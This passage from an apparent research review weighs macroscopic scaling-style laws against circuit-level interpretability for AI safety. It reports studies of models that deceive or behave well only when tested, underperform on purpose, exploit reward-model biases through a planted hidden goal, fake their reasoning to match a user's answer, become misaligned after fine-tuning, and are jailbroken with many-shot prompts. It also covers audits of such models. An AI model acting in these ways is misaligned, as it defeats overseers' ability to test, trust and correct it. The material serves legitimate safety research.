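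Persona vectors do worst on closure. If the vectors were independent controls, steering two traits at once would leave each about as strong as steering it alone. Zeng and colleagues tried all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, and both traits stayed strong in only 64. In 67 pairs, one trait stayed strong and the other was weak or fell sharply. Both fell sharply in the remaining 40, all of which were pairs of steerable traits. They added both vectors at full strength and did not compare them with random vectors of the same size, so some of the failures may come from disturbing the model too much. *PERSONA* also finds that the vectors are not fully independent, but reports that the side effects of combining them stay predictable.

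The effects on safety are harder to predict. Developers sometimes have to fine-tune a model (train it further) on data that would teach it a bad trait. In preventative steering, they add the trait's vector during this training and remove it afterwards. Adding the vector reduces the pressure to build the trait into the weights. Earlier tests had shown that this method preserves the model's general knowledge. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) also measured how often the resulting models obeyed harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test. Before steering, fine-tuning on the hallucination data had raised each model's hallucination score to between 89% and 100%.

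| Model | Hallucination score with full steering | Harmful requests obeyed, no steering | Harmful requests obeyed, full steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The hallucination vector changed the models' responses to harmful requests far more than it changed hallucination. The change happened to be for the better, perhaps because the training data had weakened the models' refusals and steering counteracted this. The sycophancy vector had smaller, inconsistent effects. In Llama, full steering cut sycophancy to 27.9%, but compliance with harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on HarmBench, although it fell on another safety test. In the larger Qwen model, HarmBench compliance ended where it started, and compliance on the other test rose from 42% to 59%. Tang and colleagues ran each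 setting once, so the small shifts may be noise, but drops of 39 to 85 points are unlikely to be.

For a given trait, scores on a test of general knowledge varied by at most 2.1 points across the three Llama and Qwen models' settings, though Llama's ranged from 58.0% to 62.9% overall. The coherence of the answers hardly changed. A developer who checked only knowledge, coherence and the trait itself would have missed the change in refusals. An engineer who heats a gas in a sealed container can calculate the new pressure from the equation of state, but nobody has an equation that relates sycophancy or hallucination to refusal. Developers who steer a model therefore have to measure its refusals separately, on more than one test.

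## The argument that safety needs circuit-level accounts

Persona vectors can change a model's refusals in ways that no known law predicts. Many safety researchers conclude from cases like this that nobody can be confident about a model without knowing its circuits, however good the macroscopic laws become. Whether they are right depends on what a developer needs to know.

### Five needs

Suppose two trained models have the same loss and the same test scores, but one behaves well only when it detects a test. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, and Hoogland gives it as the classic example of how models that behave alike in training can diverge later. A scaling law could help show that both models trained normally, since a loss far from the predicted curve would suggest a fault in the data or the code. It could not show which one is deceptive, because both lie on the curve.

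A model's behaviour in a new situation is easier to predict if the situation is only slightly new. For new data of the same kind as the training data, singular learning theory relates a Bayesian learner's extra loss to its learning coefficient. Hoogland extends this to small changes in the mix of data, such as slightly more computer code and less encyclopedia text. He expands the model's average behaviour in powers of the change, and the susceptibility gives the first correction. For larger changes he suggests calculating further terms, and hopes that two will be enough, as they often are in physics. But such an expansion can miss a sudden change. For example, the density of steam at 150 °C, and the rate at which it rises as the steam cools, can't be used to predict that the steam will condense at 100 °C.

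Finding a hidden objective is harder still, because a law relates quantities that somebody has already decided to measure. A developer who suspected that a model favoured one political party could measure the bias, and might even discover how it grows during training, but no law would have led them to suspect it. An aggregate measurement could at most give a warning, such as an unexplained bump in a training curve, and someone would still have to find the cause.

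Macroscopic laws are most useful for predicting how changing one thing will affect others, as when an engineer heats a gas. Similar equations for a model's behaviour would let a developer repair a fault and calculate the side effects without knowing anything about circuits, but the results on hallucination and refusal show that such equations are a long way off. The known laws can help a developer choose a learning rate for the repair, but they concern the average loss. A 1% rise in that average might mean that the model's answers are slightly worse everywhere, or that it has forgotten one language, such as Welsh.

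Finally, someone has to decide whether to release the model. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a safety case as an assessable argument that shows how the developer has reduced the risks to an appropriate level. It discusses two such arguments for misaligned models, that the model is unable to do the harm or that safeguards would stop it if it tried. A law relating capability to compute could support the first argument before training began if it showed that the planned model would fall far short of a dangerous level. The law would not help if the finished model concealed its ability in tests. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found that a team of auditors could not reliably tell models that underperformed on purpose from harmless ones.

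### Equal aggregates, different computations

The central argument for circuit-level accounts runs as follows.

1. Training rewards a network for its outputs on the training data, whatever computation produces them.
2. Two networks with the same architecture and the same loss can therefore reach their outputs by different computations.
3. Different computations can give different outputs on inputs that neither the training data nor the tests contained.
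4. Aggregate statistics, such as the loss and the sharpness, can be equal for both networks.
5. To know which network they have, people therefore need an account of the computation itself.

A network with two weights is enough to show that this can happen. Suppose its output, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, determines whether someone is sent a confidential file. The input x₁ is +1 if the person is an administrator and −1 if not, and x₂ is +1 if the person claims to be an administrator and −1 if not. In the training data everyone tells the truth, so x₁ and x₂ are always equal. The correct output is +1 for administrators and −1 for everyone else, so the loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². The output of network A, with weights (1, 0), depends only on whether the person is an administrator, while the output of network B, with weights (0, 1), depends only on whether the person claims to be one.

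| Quantity | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the squared weights | 1 | 1 |
| Sharpness | 4 | 4 |
| Learning coefficient | ½ | ½ |
| Output for an impostor | −1 (refuses) | +1 (sends the file) |

Swapping the two weights turns A into B, and swapping x₁ and x₂ leaves the training data unchanged. Any statistic of the weights and the training data that ignores which weight is which must therefore be equal for both networks, so measuring more of these aggregates would not help. Someone could tell the networks apart by testing them with an impostor, if they thought of it, or by inspecting the weights, if they knew which input each weight was attached to.

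Real networks are rarely mirror images of each other, so their aggregate measures may well differ. The nested rule and the equal-count rule for parentheses agreed on all the training data, but Wang and Murfet found strings that raised the learning coefficient of one and barely affected that of the other. An aggregate measure of internal structure can therefore separate two solutions that have the same loss. However, Wang and Murfet knew both rules in advance and had networks that followed each. Someone with one unfamiliar network would get a number but not know which rule it corresponded to, just as a measured density identifies a metal only for someone with a table of densities.

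Hoogland hopes eventually to find a correspondence between the algorithms a network can learn and the geometry of its loss, similar to the exact one logicians have found between proofs and computer programs. If it existed, researchers could read almost everything they cared about from the geometry. Measurements this detailed would amount to a circuit-level account reached by another route, and would have little in common with a temperature or a pressure.

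It is also unclear how often models with the same loss compute differently. Networks trained in different ways often develop similar internal representations, and if the similarity were strong enough, two models with the same loss would usually compute in the same way. Simon and colleagues list among their open problems in what sense these representations are similar. The parentheses models are evidence against such a strong similarity, since some learned one rule and some the other from identical training data.

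Even if all its premises are true, the argument shows only that safety needs more than aggregates, and better-chosen tests might meet that need. Circuit-level accounts can meet it only if researchers can produce them for large models and the accounts are accurate enough to tell A from B.

### Tracing circuits in Claude

The AI company Anthropic published a detailed attempt at a circuit-level account in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic was then selling.

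A language model has attention layers, which move information between tokens, and other layers that process the information at each token. Units in these other layers tend to do several unrelated jobs each, which makes them hard to interpret, so researchers work with a more readable copy.

1. They train a second network to imitate the processing layers using features instead of the original units. The copy for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.
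2. For a single prompt, they put the features in place of the processing layers. They add an error term wherever the copy differs from the original, and keep the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the earlier ones.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to the later ones, and draw the result as a graph.
4. They delete the parts with little influence on the answer, then group and label the rest by hand.
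5. They suppress or swap groups of features in the original model, and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model's attribution graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". An aggregate statistic such as accuracy on questions about capitals could not have shown that the model identified the state as an intermediate step.

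Another case matters more for safety. Haiku had to calculate cos(23423) and multiply it by 5, and the user said they had got 4. The model's written working looked like an ordinary calculation, but in the graph the value of the cosine came from dividing the user's 4 by 5. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the user's answer, the working changed to match. They caution that they already had a clear guess about what they would find.

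They also examined a model in which Samuel Marks and colleagues had planted a goal. Marks and colleagues had trained it on invented documents about supposed biases of reward models, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate and poems that end with a verse about the poem. They then rewarded the model for exploiting some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. Afterwards it also exploited biases it had not been rewarded for exploiting, which suggested a general goal of pleasing reward models.

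Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represented the biases. It was active in all 100 short conversations, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability that the model would add a verse about its poem from about 48% to 12%. When asked about law schools, the model went on to advise calling the emergency services in 42% of sampled answers and urged the user to vote in 56%. Suppression reduced these rates to 6% and 0%.

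When asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate" partly because of the bias features, but mostly because training had also built a separate, direct habit of recommending it. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to vegetables. The difference between these causes matters to a developer planning a repair because removing the goal might leave the habit in place. Measuring how often the model mentions chocolate would not separate the two.

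### How much of a model the accounts cover

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They found signs that Haiku planned its rhymes ahead in about half the poems they studied. For the rest, they could not tell whether Haiku didn't plan ahead or their copy of the model lacked the features to show it.

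One way to measure coverage is to run the copy without error terms. Ameisen and colleagues did this for a smaller, 18-layer model, using a copy with 10 million features. The copy's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The copy's average error in reproducing the layers was about 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for the copy of Haiku, even though the Haiku copy had three times as many features.

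A copy that matches a model's outputs may not work in the same way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, in which an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, in which its intermediate steps match too. Networks A and B are behaviourally faithful to each other on the training data, although they use different inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness over a particular distribution of data, so an account could match a model step by step on ordinary text and still fail on unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues likewise acknowledge that even a copy with no error on its training data might have learned a fundamentally different function.

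They therefore tested the mechanisms by intervening. For pairs of features, they predicted how strongly one influenced the other, then switched off the first and measured the change in the second. The rank correlation between predicted and measured influence was 0.72, so the predicted order accounts for about half the variation in the measured one. They also disturbed the copy and the original in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes were fairly similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The direction drifted gradually over further layers, but the size of the effect could become badly wrong. Copies with more features matched the original's activations better but had worse errors in effect size, which is one measure of whether the copy worked in the same way.

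Later work on image generators gives similar figures. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports median rank correlations between 0.57 and 0.69 in tests that switched off single features in three models. Its results also depend heavily on the choice of measure. A check of how much of a feature's activity the graph accounts for gave a median error of 42.6% for one model and 20.3% for another. Most of the gap arose because the first model's features were much weaker, which inflates percentage error. Among that model's graphs with stronger features, the median error was 26.5%.

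Some failures affect the inputs that an auditor would care about. When a user asked Haiku for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, it refused, but Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why because almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was error. Their graphs also took the attention patterns as given. If a story mentions Aunt Sally and then breaks off after a second "Aunt", the graph connects the answer "Sally" to the earlier word but does not show why the model attended to that word. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added an explanation of attention patterns to the graphs.

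The labels people give to features are another source of error. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could catch the mistake because they could check every addition problem. Features that concern dangerous requests can't be checked this way, because there is no complete list of inputs to test.

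### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers can test auditing methods by planting something in a model for auditors to find. Marks and colleagues gave their reward-pleasing model to four teams that did not know its goal, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. The exercise was therefore better evidence for letting auditors see the training data than for studying circuits.

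For a larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia in discussions of policy. They taught each behaviour through either documents describing it or example conversations, and used two methods of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. An AI agent then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool.

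| Agent's tools | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, with many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, with many automatic samples of what the model expects a user to write | 53.2% |
| Chat, with many automatically written openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, with steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools needed no access to the model's internals. The easiest models to audit had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On those models, the five tools that used internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, these tools did three or four percentage points worse than chat alone. Steering towards honesty was harmful overall because the models often admitted to faults they did not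 have, and the agent followed the false leads.

Access to a model's internals helped a great deal in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features about government and regulation. Automatically written conversation openings did better still, with 15. Another model wrote code that merely memorised the answers to tests. The agent saw features related to programming contests but still asked general questions about puzzles.

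None of the tools traced a circuit, so the results are only indirect evidence about circuit-level accounts. Of the five tools that used the model's internals, two were steering vectors and the others summarised or decoded activations. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that a behaviour planted by brief extra training may be easier to find than one that emerges gradually.

Anthropic has also used interpretability on its own models before release. In the system card (a report on testing and safety) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, its researchers described internal representations connected with recognising a test. When they suppressed these, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggested that some of its good conduct in tests depended on recognising them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it said it had experimented with interpretability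 to understand why the model behaved in certain ways and to catch problems that standard tests might miss. This work helped the company interpret its behavioural tests, which a scaling law could not have done, but it did not involve a full account of how either model worked.

### The pragmatic and ambitious camps

Simon and colleagues describe interpretability researchers as recently divided into an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic one, which wants targeted interventions for particular cases. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, said it had moved from the first approach to the second. It would start from a problem that mattered for safety, try simple methods first, and judge progress by measured results on test tasks. It cited the work on test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example.

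Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious goal the same month. He argued that understanding is most valuable when researchers cannot tell from a model's behaviour which of two hypotheses is true, for instance whether it is scheming. He compared this kind of understanding to examining a program with a debugger instead of guessing from its printed output. He also expected future systems to differ greatly from today's, so he favoured knowledge that would carry over to them. As evidence of progress, he pointed to his team's small language models, in which almost all the weights are zero and the circuits are much simpler.

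The ambitious position depends on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that allow networks to generalise. Without it, they argue, mechanistic interpretability is intractable. Circuit tracing gives the conjecture some support, since a few dozen features can explain part of how Haiku answers a question. But the method gave insight on a quarter of prompts, and those may be the easy ones.

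The pragmatic position leaves room for a thermodynamic approach if its tools work better than the alternatives. A pragmatist would use one coarse variable if it detected dangerous requests better than a list of features did, as DeepMind's simple direction did. Steering towards honesty did not meet this condition in AuditBench. Pragmatic methods also resemble the rules for boilers more than they resemble Carnot's theory. An inspector could trust a pressure test because it had been used on many boilers, whereas Carnot's limit applied even to engines that nobody had built. Like the pressure test, a tool that works on AuditBench's 14 planted behaviours is supported only by the cases it has been tried on, and it may fail on a concealed objective unlike any of them.

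If the ambitious camp succeeds, macroscopic laws will remain useful for planning and training, and researchers may be able to derive some of them from circuits, but developers will not need them to tell network A from network B. If Explanatory Optimism is false, a complete account of a model's circuits might exist that no one could understand. Developers would then have to rely on coarse variables and tests, even if they could not find good enough ones.

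## Whether behaviour, as well as loss, follows macroscopic laws

Researchers who hope for a thermodynamics of neural networks and those who insist on studying circuits both accept that scaling laws can predict a model's loss, but they disagree about how much they can infer from this about its behaviour. Simon and colleagues list performance among the things their theory should describe, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it will deceive a user or help someone make a weapon. Researchers have proposed several macroscopic laws for quantities more closely related to such behaviour than loss is.

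We can ask three questions about a law of behaviour. Has anyone used it to predict a result in advance? Does it hold for other models, as Carnot's limit holds for every working substance? Can a developer set the quantity that controls the behaviour?

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that a smooth fall in loss might hide abrupt changes in what a model can do. Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). The smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic problems such as adding three-digit numbers, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion weights. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, with the rise at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from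 the small ones.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo attributed apparent emergent abilities to the scoring. For example, a model might have the same probability of getting each step of a ten-step task right, but earn credit only if every step is right.

| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
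| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Accuracy on each step can improve steadily with scale while the score for the whole task stays near zero and then shoots up. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation for sudden jumps on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the scores improved smoothly with model size. Two strict scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced sudden "abilities" in image networks by choosing a strict rule.

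Strict scoring explains many of the jumps in performance, but the jumps can still be dangerous. A ten-step cyberattack fails if any step fails, so a score that counts only complete success is often the one that matters for safety. A forecaster could calculate the jump from the accuracy on each step, but would have to know how many steps the task takes and whether errors on different steps are independent. Errors are not independent if a model notices an early mistake and goes back to correct it.

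In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss got about the same scores on a range of tests, so the loss behaved like a state variable for ability. On some tests, however, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, even when the scoring was continuous. All-or-nothing scoring therefore explains many sudden abilities, but not all. Developers can lower the loss by a predictable amount, but they don't know where a test's threshold lies until a model has crossed it.

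### The length of task a model can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarises many abilities in one number, the 50% time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the time people need. The horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%, so a model with a horizon of one hour completes about half the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

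METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the horizons of the leading models lie near a straight line when plotted against release date, so the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The doubling time depends on how far back the trend starts. The last column of this table extends each trend for one year from Claude Opus 4.5.

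| Models released since | Doubling time | Horizon a year after 320 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

The forecasts differ by a factor of almost five after one year. Later estimates are closer to the middle row. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) found a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gave a figure of about four months.

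The most recent measurements are the least reliable. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) described a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) warned that METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was at least that long. If a model completes most of even the longest tasks, METR can no longer tell from the data the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. METR also did not consider its June figures robust, including the one for GPT-5.6 Sol.

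The trend transfers well, since models from rival companies follow roughly one line. It has predicted less well. Horizons kept growing exponentially, but the doubling time of about seven months that fitted 2019 to 2025 was too long for later models. The trend is least useful for control, because its only variable is the release date, which stands in for money, compute and better methods. A developer who wanted to keep a model's horizon below ten hours could not use the trend to work out how much to train it. The horizon also measures only what a model can do. Two models with ten-hour horizons could differ completely in whether they would repair a program or sabotage it.

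### Optimising an imperfect reward

Reward over-optimisation is a better test for macroscopic laws, because it concerns how a model behaves under training pressure. Developers often fit a reward model to people's judgements of which of two answers is better. The reward model captures these judgements imperfectly, so if a language model trains against it for too long, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

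In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how fast this happens. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion weights stood in for the human judges. It labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and Gao and colleagues used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and scored the results with the large model, which they called the gold reward.

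They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model's weights. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model's distribution of answers has not changed and grows as the new distribution moves away from the old one. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward is

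d(α − βd) for best-of-n

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants to fit. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for instance, the gain from best-of-n rises to 1.25 at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. It then falls, and at d = 5 the chosen answers are no better than the original ones.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the gold reward up to n = 60,000. Few laws of model behaviour have passed such a test. The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. In reinforcement learning, α was the same for every size, so only β had to be predicted for a new size.

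The law transfers less well between methods. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement in gold reward, and also to reach the point where gold reward began to decline. Two models at the same KL divergence can therefore have very different gold rewards, depending on how they were optimised. KL divergence thus falls short of being a state variable like temperature, which has the same meaning for a gas however the gas was heated. Gao and colleagues explain that a model can change its answers a great deal in ways unrelated to the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially.

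They also considered what causes the decline. Suppose the proxy score were the gold score plus independent random noise of the same variance, with both normally distributed. An answer that the proxy rated two points above average would then have an expected gold score only one point above average. Harder optimisation would raise the gold score by less than the proxy score, but would never lower it. Since the gold score did fall, either the noise was of a different kind or something else was going wrong, and the formula does not show which.

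The same formula fits some "direct alignment" methods, which train a language model straight from pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula for reinforcement learning to models' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, did about equally well. These methods therefore show the same rise and fall, but the data are not enough to choose between the reinforcement learning formula and the quadratic in d.

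Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simple model in which optimisation means choosing among candidate answers whose quality varies at random. The best of N independent, normally distributed candidates is typically about σ√(2 log N) better than average, where σ is the standard deviation of their quality. A KL divergence of K allows a choice among roughly e^K candidates. But nobody can choose well among more candidates than the data can rank, so with M comparisons the greatest possible gain is about

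σ√(2 min(K, log pM))

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula also tells a developer when to stop. K should be about log pM, because a smaller K wastes some of the data and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by 2.3, which for best-of-n means choosing from ten times as many answers.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain depends on data. They used a reward model with 70 billion weights to supply up to 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. The peak gain followed the square root of log M, which explained 97% to 99% of its variation. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root did almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%), and the difference was not significant. When they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the share explained fell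 to about 95% or 96%. They derived the form of the curve from theory and fitted only its height and slope, so the result is stronger than if they had chosen the curve that looked best.

These laws do well on control because developers can choose how many comparisons to collect, how large a reward model to train and how far to optimise. Their remaining weakness is the source of the true reward, which a network supplied in the experiments. Aouad and colleagues did not test their formula on human preferences or on models whose weights they had trained against the proxy. A developer would have to measure human judgements to find the constants, and the laws describe only the errors that show up in those judgements.

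Other effects of the same kind of training do not transfer between models. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) describes experiments with direct preference optimisation, a direct alignment method with a setting that controls how strongly training pushes the model towards the preferred answers. In Mistral-7B, small changes in this setting caused jumps in performance on logic tests, and the result depended on the path taken to reach the setting, which physicists call hysteresis. The same procedure did not produce this pattern in LLaMA-2-7B or Qwen-1.5-7B, which are about the same size. The paper states that its physics vocabulary is a way to organise the results, and it makes no thermodynamic claim.

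### Emergent misalignment as a phase transition

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. They called this emergent misalignment. This result raises the question of whether a model changes phase suddenly during fine-tuning, and which quantity would reveal the change.

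Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in Emergent Misalignment*, looked for order parameters in the answers themselves. They described candidates in plain English, such as how aligned or how wordy an answer is, had a language model score them, and calculated how much of the total change in the answers each one accounted for. According to Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, alignment accounted for only about 3% of the change and shifted last, after style and persona. Alignment is the quantity that matters most for safety here, but it captures far less of the change than density captures of the difference between steam and water.

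Scoring can also make such a transition look more sudden than it is, as it did with abilities. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, point out that nobody has a smooth, well-calibrated measure of alignment. A common test, which they also used, counts an answer as misaligned if a judge model rates its alignment below 30 out of 100 and its coherence above 50. Suppose the alignment ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and their average falls from 60 to 50, 40 and 30. The share of answers rated below 30 then rises from 0.1% to 2%, 16% and 50%.

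A measurement inside the network might avoid this problem. Edward Turner and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B to be misaligned by changing it along a single direction, and reported a sharp transition in that direction during training. Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment in the same model with risky financial advice as the training data, and induced misalignment. They also saw the direction turn abruptly at about step 200 of the first round, but this did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers and did not recur when they trained the model on good advice and then on bad advice again.

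Rao and colleagues also found that answer length was a hidden variable in their experiment. At first, just 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model and protect it from further bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the model became misaligned again in the next round. A gas law would fail in the same way if someone had changed the amount of gas between measurements without noticing.

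Schreiber and Goldstein tested how far the phenomenon transfers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, with between 4 and 671 billion weights, on insecure code, and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned, but only two of the open models did so consistently, and three more did so with one of two random seeds. Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and loss of alignment, and the consistent cases all had more than 200 billion weights. That threshold did not hold for reckless medical advice, since all 12 models fine-tuned on it became misaligned on the same benchmark.

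Developers can sometimes reduce misalignment with little loss of task performance by stopping training early or lowering the learning rate. In the open models that became misaligned after code training, the last safe checkpoint had already learned 93% of the coding task on average. For GPT-4o, whose checkpoints are not available to outsiders, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its default removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance. But the last safe checkpoint ranged from step 8 to step 36 of about 40, and nobody could calculate it in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein found it by testing every checkpoint. They counted a checkpoint as safe if its alignment did not differ significantly from that of the copy trained on secure code, so they could have missed small effects. When the training data was medical advice, misalignment appeared so early that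 stopping in time always meant losing more than a tenth of the task performance.

The share of bad examples is another quantity that developers can set. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures in which between 10% and 90% of the examples were correct. Their graphs show a curved relationship, with little harm to moral alignment until more than 75% of the examples are wrong, and none for code. Elsewhere in the paper they put the turning point at 50%, and in their conclusion they warn of a dramatic drop in safety when only 10% are wrong. Their experiment suggests that a threshold exists but does not establish where it is.

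The most promising order parameter so far came from interpretability. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features, then looked for those that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. One, which they called the toxic persona feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding its direction to the original model's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations suppressed the misalignment. They could sometimes predict from the feature's activity that a training procedure would produce misalignment before tests of the model's answers detected any.

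This feature is useful for warning and control even if we don't know which circuits it belongs to. However, Wang and colleagues found it by comparing GPT-4o with versions they already knew to be misaligned. Unlike a thermometer, which works on any gas, the autoencoder describes the activations of only one model, so a developer with a different model would need a new autoencoder and a new search.

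### Predicting when prompts and steering flip a model

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to giving an equation of state for a behaviour. It studies two ways to change a trained model's behaviour without retraining it: filling the prompt with examples of the desired behaviour, and adding a steering vector to the activations. Filling the prompt with examples can defeat safety training. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker writes a prompt with dozens or hundreds of examples of an assistant behaving badly, and the model eventually continues the pattern.

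They asked models whether they would make various statements, with yes or no as the only answers. Each set of 1,000 questions belonged to a persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one, whose answers the model would not normally give. They treated the model as a Bayesian reasoner that assigns some probability to the persona, which they call its belief. Each example in the prompt is evidence for the persona, though later examples add less than earlier ones. Steering at a given strength shifts the logarithm of the odds in favour of the persona by a fixed amount, whatever the prompt contains. If N is the number of examples and m the steering strength, the logarithm of the odds that the model gives the persona's answer is

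am + b + γN^(1−α)

where a, b, γ and α are constants that they fitted to measurements. The constant b is the model's starting position, which is negative for a persona that the model normally avoids. The model is equally likely to give either answer when the whole expression is zero, so one can solve for the number of examples that flips it.

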